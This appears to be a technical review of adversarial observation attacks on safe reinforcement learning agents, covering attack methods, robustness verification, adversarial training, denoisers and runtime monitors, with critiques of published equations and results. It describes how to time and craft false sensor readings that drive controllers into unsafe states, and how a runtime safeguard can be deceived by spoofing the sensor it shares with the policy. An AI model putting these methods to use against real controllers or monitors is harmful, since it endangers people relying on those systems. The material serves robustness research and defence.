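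All of these formulas express only that some quantity must always stay within limits. The fit adjusts the numbers in a template but not its structure, so to attack a property about the order of events, the attacker has to guess that order first. If the real rule were "slow down within five steps of entering a bend", fitting the template G(v < p) would yield only a single top speed, no matter how many runs the attacker recorded.

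The cost signal in step 2 also gives the attacker substantial information, because it shows at every step whether the victim is breaking the rule. An attacker who receives this signal during practice could use it as the reward to train an attack policy, without needing the formula.

### Choosing the moment to attack

The mining-guided attack alters only some observations, whereas earlier attacks on safe reinforcement learning altered all of them. At each step, the attacker computes the robustness value of the current state under the mined formula and compares it with the last 20 values. If the current value is at or below their 10th percentile, the attacker picks a target action and uses signed gradient steps to search for a false observation that would induce it. This search follows the Safety Violation Attack but drops the condition that the victim must appear closer to its goal.

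This threshold changes with the victim's behaviour. A robot that drifts steadily towards a wall reaches a new low at every step, so the attacker alters every observation, but the attacker does nothing while the robot is moving away from the wall, even if it is still very close.

The rule can also miss the moment when the attacker has to act. In the four-cell corridor, the attacker has to deceive the agent in cell 1. If the attacker waits for the agent to reach cell 2, next to the hazard, the attack fails because the agent never gets there.

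### Results of the mining-guided attack

Fan and colleagues attacked one victim in each of the three tasks. PointCircle rewards a robot for staying close to a circle that extends beyond two walls, PointGoal has one goal and eight obstacles, and Swimmer rewards fast swimming under limits on speed and position. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, and the results under attack come from 200 runs per setting. The table compares each victim's results without an attack to its results under the white-box attack at the largest ε.

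| Task | ε | Violation rate, no attack | Violation rate, attack | Average cost, no attack | Average cost, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 0.20 | 4% | over 90% | 1.30 | over 400 |
| PointGoal | 0.20 | 59% | 90% | 9.19 | over 60 |
| Swimmer | 0.15 | 28% | over 90% | 3.67 | over 100 |

The 4% figure for PointCircle assumes that the reported 96% "success rate" refers to safe runs. The attack succeeds most clearly in PointCircle. In PointGoal, the victim already violated its constraint in most runs, so the attack could cause fewer additional violations.

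Fan and colleagues also report attack efficiency, which they define as the average cost per run divided by ε. The printed values don't follow from this definition. For the white-box attack on PointCircle, the average cost is above 400 and ε is 0.20, so the efficiency should be above 2,000, but the printed value is 0.57. The values may still be useful for comparing attacks within a row if Fan and colleagues calculated them all the same way.

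| Task | ε | White-box | Policy known | Dynamics known | Black-box | Random noise | Gradient | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| PointGoal | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Swimmer | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Fan and colleagues claim that their attack consistently outperforms the baselines. This holds for the white-box version in these rows, but the black-box version does no better than random noise in PointCircle and worse than the gradient attack in two of the three tasks. The gradient attack has an advantage because it uses the victim's gradients.

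Weak substitutes may explain the poor black-box results. In PointGoal, even with direct control of the robot, the adversary produced an average cost of 15.4, compared with 9.19 for the unattacked victim, so its target actions were not very dangerous. In Swimmer, the substitute policy had an average cost of 161.85, while the victim it was supposed to resemble had a cost of 3.67.

### Greedy choices and transitions from the wrong state

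The mining-guided attack minimises the robustness value at the next step. Fan and colleagues argue that this can remain effective over many steps because the future of an MDP depends only on its current state. This Markov property means that the attacker doesn't need to know how the victim reached its current state, but it doesn't imply that the state with the lowest margin now leads to the worst outcome later. For example, the greedy attacker fails in the layout with the wall, which is also an MDP.

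The equations also calculate the victim's next state from the wrong starting state. Fan and colleagues write s for the true state, s′ for the false observation, a′ for the action the victim takes in response and f for the transition function. They calculate the next state as f(s′, a′), but it should be f(s, a′) because a false observation doesn't change the victim's true state.

The earlier example of a car that must stay 1 metre from a wall shows the difference. The car is 1.4 metres away, ε is 0.4, and the controller moves forward by half of any reported distance above 1.2 metres.

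| Reported distance | Car moves | Next distance, from f(s′, a′) | Next distance, from f(s, a′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 (true) | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

An attacker who follows the printed equation would report 1.0 metres, which makes the car stop at a safe distance. But the most harmful reading is 1.8 metres.

This is probably a slip in notation. A proof in the same paper starts the transition from the true state, as do Jiang and colleagues, and a simulator moves the real robot in any case. But anyone who reimplements the attack from the printed equation would get different false observations from the ones intended.

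Fan and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how much a single false observation can change the next robustness value. The bound depends on how sensitive the policy, the dynamics and the robustness value are to small changes. In a test on PointCircle, 10.9% of 1,000 samples exceeded it. Fan and colleagues attribute this to numerical approximations, but a valid upper bound can't be exceeded, so at least one estimated constant must have been too low or one of the assumptions false.

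### Learning a constraint score from demonstrations

The demonstration-guided attack uses no template. Fan and colleagues start from 100 recorded runs of the victim, which contain states, actions and rewards but no costs. They then apply inverse constrained reinforcement learning, a method that infers a constraint from behaviour:

1. Train a policy, the learner, to earn a high reward while keeping its cost under the current constraint score no higher than the victim's.
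2. Adjust the constraint score ψ so that it is higher for the learner's behaviour than for the victim's.
3. Repeat both steps.

If the learner finds a high-reward shortcut that the victim never takes, the shortcut is probably forbidden, so its constraint score rises. At the end, the attacker has both the constraint score and a substitute policy π_L.

The attacker also trains a network f̂ to predict the next state. At each step, it searches for the shift δ within ε that maximises

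ψ(f̂(s, π_L(s + δ)))

All three parts are neural networks, so the attacker can compute a gradient through the whole chain and doesn't need a target action. The attacker then shows s + δ to the real victim. This formula correctly uses the true state s to predict the next state, although the printed algorithm again uses the perturbed state s + δ.

Fan and colleagues tested the attack on a four-legged "ant" and a rolling ball, with 50 runs per setting. The table gives the average cost per run. In a separate test, shown in the last two columns, they ran the maximum-cost attack once with the true constraint and once with the learned score.

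| Task | ε | No attack | Demonstration-guided | Maximum cost, true constraint | Maximum cost, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Position | 0.10 | 77.9 | about 500 | 82.9 | 47.3 |
| Ant-Velocity | 0.10 | 23.6 | over 65 | 23.3 | 24.8 |
| BallRun | 0.20 | 146.0 | about 180 | 171.3 | 156.4 |
| BallCircle | 0.20 | 0.0 | about 70 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

In Ant-Position, every baseline stayed below a cost of 150, even though they all used the victim's gradients. An attacker without the weights or the constraint can therefore do serious damage in some tasks. BallRun is weaker evidence because the victim had a cost of 146 without an attack.

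The separate test supports the learned score much less strongly. Fan and colleagues conclude from it that the score generalises to other attacks, noting that the two versions of the maximum-cost attack nearly match in Ant-Velocity, but neither version has any effect there. In Ant-Position, the cost with the learned score is below its unattacked level. It is unclear from these figures how much the score contributes to the full attack's success.

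The substitute policies for the ball also differed greatly from the victims. In BallCircle, the substitute had an average cost of 118, while the victim's was zero. In BallRun, the substitute earned a reward of 5,019, compared with the victim's 1,369.

For Ant-Velocity, Fan and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the cost per run for each ε. The bounds were 1.5 to 4.3 times the observed costs. They suggest using the bound in reverse, to find the ε needed for a desired cost. This can rule out values of ε that are too small, but doesn't show that a larger value is enough.

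### What an inferred constraint represents

A learned score may not describe the rule, even under ideal conditions. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that an exact version of this kind of learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, not just those in which failure has already happened. A good driver avoids both collisions and positions from which a collision is certain, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish the two.

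Suppose a car can brake at up to 5 m/s² and cannot steer around a tree ahead. At 20 m/s it needs 40 metres to stop, so if it is 30 metres from the tree, it will crash even under full braking. A formula such as "always more than 0 metres from the tree" gives this state a margin of 30 metres, while an ideal learned score marks it as unsafe. For an attacker who looks only one step ahead, the score is the better guide in this case because it takes speed into account.

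However, the score depends on the brakes of the car that provided the demonstrations. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² would stop within 25 metres, so the same state would be safe. The temporal formula stays correct for both cars. Qadri and colleagues therefore warn against transferring a learned constraint to a system with different dynamics.

The score also leaves out states that only an attack makes dangerous. At 50 metres from the tree, the first car can still stop if it brakes in time, so failure isn't inevitable, but an attacker can cause a crash by making it brake too late. The violation probability v(s) in the attack equation covers such states because it accounts for future false observations.

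This result also weakens a theorem in the demonstration-guided paper. Fan and colleagues show that violating the learned constraint implies violating the true one if the two constraints' scores are close in every state, but the scores are far apart at 30 metres from the tree. The theorem also evaluates the constraint in the state that the attacker reports, which may differ from the victim's real state.

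Qadri and colleagues assume that all demonstrations are safe, but Fan and colleagues didn't filter theirs. The BallRun victim had an average cost of 146, so its recordings contained many violations. A score learned from those recordings could treat the violations as acceptable behaviour.

The learned score rates one state, or one state and action, at a time. Unlike an explicit temporal formula, it can't capture the order of events unless it also takes the automaton's state as an input, and the attacker can't build that automaton without knowing the property. The same is true of expected cost. The learned score needs no template, which helps when the attacker can't guess the form of the rule or which variables it involves. But a mined limit is easier to check. Anyone who knows the true speed limit in Swimmer can see that the mined one is 0.0017 m/s too low, whereas a neural network has no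 single number to compare with the true limit.

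## Can a policy be verified or trained to withstand these attacks?

The optimal attack is also a limit on every other attack. If the best an attacker can do is raise a collision probability by 0.02, no permitted attack can raise it by more. Gross and colleagues turn this into a definition. A policy is (ε, α)-robust for a property φ if

|P\*(φ) − P(φ)| ≤ α

P(φ) is the probability of φ without an attack, and P\*(φ) is the most extreme probability an attacker can cause in the attacked MDP with changes of at most ε. P\* is Pmax if the attacker wants to make φ more likely and Pmin if the attacker wants to make it less likely. The engineer chooses α, the largest change in probability that seems acceptable.

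Two published results illustrate the definition. With ε = 1, no attack through the feature *done* can make the taxi finish one job and then drive around forever without a passenger. Pmax and P are both 0, so the policy is (1, 0)-robust for that property and feature. By contrast, an attack on the selling price can raise the stock trader's probability of bankruptcy from 0 to 0.81, so the trader is robust only for α of 0.81 or more. An engineer who accepted α = 0.1 and tested the trader with only the two FGSM attacks would measure changes of 0.08 and 0 and wrongly approve it.

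For a property with a deadline, Pmax also covers attackers who keep track of time, which makes the proof stronger. Stopping value iteration early is unsafe because a proof needs an upper bound on the optimum, and value iteration from below provides only a lower bound. In the four-cell corridor, it gives a hazard probability of 0.624 after six rounds, while the optimum is 0.667. Someone who stopped there with α = 0.65 would certify a policy that fails the test.

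The definition also limits only how much an attack can change a probability. A policy that ignores its observations is (ε, 0)-robust for every property, even if it always crashes. Showing that a policy is safe under attack requires a limit on Pmax itself, such as Pmax(F≤100 *collision*) < 0.01.

Proving that a policy is robust to attacks on each feature alone does not prove that it is robust to an attack on all of them together. Suppose a car brakes if either of its two distance sensors reports an obstacle. The car is robust to an attack on one sensor because the other still reports the obstacle, but an attacker who controls both can make the car drive into it.

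### Guarantees about rewards and actions

A guarantee about reward does not always protect a temporal logic property. The vehicle at the junction earns 10 when it advances and 12 when it rushes. Even if its return were proven never to fall below 10, an attack could still make it rush and raise its crash probability from 0.01 to 0.30.

Some reward guarantees also cover every temporal property, because they establish that an attack would not change the policy's actions and so would leave the whole run the same. According to Gross and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues could guarantee this for every frame of a run in games such as Pong. In the attacked MDP, this corresponds to a permissive policy with exactly one action in each reachable state.

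A guarantee that the taxi's actions stay unchanged is stricter than a property requires. Attacks through *done* can, with probability 0.44, make the taxi drive around forever with a passenger on board, so the guarantee would fail for this feature. Yet the same attacks can never make the taxi drive around forever without a passenger.

### What the 2026 tools check

The two COOL-MC studies from 2026 mainly verify policies without an attacker. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* computes a survival probability of 0.8751 for its trained policy, which matches the highest that any policy can achieve in the model. The lowest is 0.633. Both limits are calculated over all possible treatments, not over false observations.

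They still imply a crude robustness guarantee. A false observation can only make the policy choose a different treatment, so no observation attack can push survival below 0.633. The policy is therefore (ε, 0.25)-robust for survival at every ε. This guarantee requires no analysis of the network, but it is too loose to be reassuring because it allows up to 24 additional deaths per 100 modelled patients.

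The study also removes input features one at a time and measures the effect on survival. Removing a feature has the same effect on the network as always reading it as 0, so this resembles a fixed false observation with no limit on how far it can be from the true value. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours ranks as the policy's most important feature in 93.4% of states, so that reading would be an obvious place to look for an attack.

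The bridge-maintenance study comes closer to an attack. In it, Dennis Gross replaces some true observations with false ones, rebuilds the Markov chain and computes the failure probability again:

| What the policy observes | Largest change to the feature | Probability that a bridge fails |
|---|---|---|
| the truth | 0 | 0.0355 |
| the condition of bridge 1, rounded to one of three values | 2 points on a scale from 0 to 9 | 0.0354 |
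| always one of the last four years of the plan | 16 years out of 20 | 0.0754 |

The false year more than doubles the failure probability, so the policy is not robust to changes of 16 years for any α below about 0.04. The rounding has almost no effect, but it is only one of many ways to change the condition of bridge 1 by up to two points. An attacker could choose a different false value in each state, and the study did not search for the worst choice.

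*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tests policies in simulation instead of verifying them. One demonstration uses FGSM to attack, at every step, a policy that must drive a car out of a valley within 200 steps. The false observations change the policy's action mostly near the start and while the car builds up momentum. The results don't include how often the car fails to reach the top in time, which would be the violation probability of a simple "eventually" property with a deadline.

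A user could add such a check, because the tool can run the user's own code before and after each step. But simulation can only bound the effect of the attack it runs. If a policy never violates the property in 3,000 independent runs under a fixed attack, its violation probability under that attack is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, though a different attack could still succeed every time.

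*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for starting positions from which a team of agents earns unusually little reward. The agents receive true observations, and the method involves no attacks.

### Retraining the taxi

An engineer who finds a weakness can train the policy further while the attack is running, which is called adversarial training. Gross and colleagues tried this on the taxi. Their property impact attack on *done* had made the taxi drive its second passenger around forever with probability 0.19. After 5,000 more training episodes under this attack, the impact of *done* fell to 0, but the impact of every other feature was now 1.

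Gross and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can protect a policy against one property attack and expose it to others, but the figures permit another reading. An impact of 1 means that the attack changes a probability from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Attacks on the other features may therefore cause the retrained taxi to drive around forever, or the taxi may already do so without an attack and the attacks stop it. Gross and colleagues report only the impacts, not the unattacked probability needed to tell these cases apart.

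The second possibility is plausible, because the first would require the taxi to finish a job, pick up another passenger and keep refuelling under each of the attacks on nine different features.

The 0 for *done* is also weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because it was measured with the FGSM attack used in training. Before retraining, that attack had an impact of 0.19, while the optimal attack had an impact of 0.44. Running the exact checker on the retrained policy would show whether the weakness is gone. The check took nine seconds on the original policy.

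The experiment covers one policy, one property and one random seed, so it shows that retraining can have side effects but not how common they are. It also lacks a comparison with a taxi trained for 5,000 more episodes without an attack, so some of the change may come from the extra training itself.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar limit when the attacker is another agent in the same environment. Adversarial retraining worked against a known adversary in a two-player contest, but failed when the attackers retrained and their number changed.

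### Training against an estimated worst case

Training against a single attack prepares the policy for that attack. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, instead train a safe reinforcement learning policy against an estimate of the worst cost that any attack could cause. The estimate satisfies

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · the average, over the next states s′, of max over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q(s′, a′)

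where c is the cost of the current step and Ω is the permissive policy. This is the attack equation with a discounted cost in place of the violation probability. It takes later attacks into account, unlike the critics of Liu and colleagues, which assume that the attack stops after one step. Training then keeps the estimated worst-case cost below the safety limit.

To find Ω(s′), Xu and colleagues use convex relaxation, which encloses all the outputs that a network can produce for a range of inputs. The enclosure may include some impossible actions, so it tends to overestimate the danger. (The printed training target takes the minimum over Ω(s′) rather than the maximum, which would estimate the lowest cost instead. It is probably a slip, since the minimum is correct for a worst-case reward.)

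The method is aimed at attacks that change gradually. If pₜ is the shift that the attacker adds to the observation at step t, then

‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ε̄ₜ, with ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + k‖pₜ₋₁‖

where k lies between 0 and 1. The limit ε̄ₜ grows as the attack continues. In the experiments, each shift must also stay within the usual ε. Two such shifts can never differ by more than 2ε in any feature, so the extra rule only takes options away from the attacker, and it has no effect once ε̄ₜ reaches 2ε. An optimal attacker without this rule would be at least as strong.

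Training also limits how strongly each of the victim's rewards correlates with earlier ones, so that an attacker can learn less from past rewards. A second constraint limits how quickly the distribution of recent rewards can change.

Xu and colleagues tested the policies on a simulated ball and car, in Run and Circle tasks like those of Liu and colleagues. They used random noise, the maximal action difference attack (MAD), the maximum-cost attack and a new gradual attack, which is designed to lower the reward and raise the cost at once. Under noise and MAD, the TCRL policies had a cost of 0 in every task. The table gives the average cost under the maximum-cost attack before the slash and under the gradual attack after it.

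| Task | Ordinary training | Trained against the maximum-cost attack | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 76.4 / 75.4 | 8.6 / 25.3 | 15.6 / 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 10.6 / 241.5 | 4.6 / 29.3 | 6.6 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 25.6 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 2.8 | 7.6 / 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 282 / 30.8 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 0.2 |

Both defences help a lot in most cases, and each has the lower cost under the attack it was built to resist. An attacker can choose the most effective attack, so the highest cost under any attack is the more useful figure. By that measure, TCRL does better in the two ball tasks, while the policies trained against the maximum-cost attack do better in the two car tasks, where their highest costs are 5.4 (under MAD) and 0.4.

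The gradual attack is a weak test of TCRL. In Car-Run, it raised the policy's reward from 760 to 900 and its cost from 0 to only 0.18. The attacker aims to minimise the reward minus a fraction of the cost, so it would have done better by leaving the observations alone. The same is true in the other three tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to the policy's cautious strategy.

They also trained TCRL without one of its two parts. Removing the worst-case cost estimate raised the cost under the gradual attack in all four tasks, for example from 0.2 to 20.5 in Car-Run. Removing the reward constraints lowered the reward in all four tasks, but it also reduced the cost to 0 in Ball-Circle and Car-Run. The low costs therefore seem to come mainly from the worst-case estimate.

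None of these tests involves a temporal logic formula. Protecting a policy's ability to satisfy one would require redefining the cost as in a maximum-cost attack on a formula.

### Cleaning the observations

*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) distinguishes proactive defences, which act during training, from reactive ones. A denoiser is a reactive defence placed between the sensors and the policy to remove adversarial noise from each observation.

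Denoisers make mistakes, so they need checking too. *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to verify teams of cooperating agents with or without attacks and with or without denoisers. In the paper's benchmarks, this method scaled better than naive model checking.

For a single agent, a fixed denoiser D becomes part of the policy. The victim responds to a false observation ŝ with π(D(ŝ)) instead of π(ŝ), and the rest of the attacked MDP stays the same. For example, in the corridor with ε = 1, a reading of 0 or 3 during a run must be false, because a run ends in either cell.

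| Denoiser | Hazard probability, no attack | Hazard probability, optimal attack |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2/3 |
| changes 0 to 1 and 3 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| changes only 3 to 2 | 0 | 2/7 |
| changes 1 to 0 by mistake | 2/7 | 2/3 |

The first denoiser makes the agent completely robust, although it doesn't always recover the true cell. If the agent is in cell 2 and the attacker reports 1, the denoiser does not correct the reading, but the policy goes Left whether it reads 1 or 2. The last denoiser creates a hazard even without an attack, so a check should cover the agent's behavior both with and without one.

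Cleaning observations does not help against an attacker who acts in the environment, because the policy's observations are already accurate. In experiments reported in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a noise-based defence called CAMP had no effect on hostile agents.

### A runtime monitor for STL

A safeguard can also check the policy's actions. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, place one between a learned policy and the throttle of a simulated F-16. In the basic version of the task, the aircraft's speed must stay within 5% of a target during the last ten seconds of a 60-second run. The safeguard works as follows:

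1. Before deployment, fit a simple model that predicts the next speed, and record its errors in ordinary runs.
2. Find the error q that 70% of these predictions do not exceed.
3. At each step, predict the speed up to six steps ahead for each permitted throttle setting, with a margin of error based on q.
4. Compute the lowest STL robustness value within that margin.
5. Choose a setting that keeps this value positive, or the one with the highest value if none does.

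Steps 1 and 2 use conformal prediction, which turns past errors into intervals with a known coverage. The method does not assume a particular error distribution, but it does assume that later errors come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A robust version widens the intervals so that the coverage still holds if the new distribution stays within a fixed statistical distance of the old one.

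An attacker has no reason to stay within that limit. Suppose the target is 500 feet per second and the real speed is 530, which is 6% too high. If the attacker makes the sensor report 500 and the safeguard reads the same sensor, the safeguard detects no error and doesn't intervene. The recorded errors don't cover this case because nobody was falsifying the sensor when the model made them.

The coverage is also modest, as each interval contains the next speed with a probability of about 70%. If the errors were independent, six intervals in a row would all be correct only about 12% of the time. The guarantee for single predictions therefore doesn't cover the whole run, and the evidence for the safeguard is mainly experimental.

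In their hardest test, Beirami and Islam imposed a stricter speed limit and combined a different aerodynamic model, a throttle cap, sensor noise, delays and a sudden change of target. The policy met its specification in 12 of 20 runs on its own, in 15 with a simpler rule-based filter and in 19 with the conformal safeguard. The safeguard's four-run lead over the simpler filter could be due to chance. The disturbances were severe, but they were not chosen step by step to cause a violation.

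A safeguard with its own trustworthy sensor would be much harder to deceive. The attacker could still mislead the policy, but only into actions that the safeguard permits in the true state. If the system is small enough to model, one could remove the forbidden actions from the attacked MDP and recompute Pmax.
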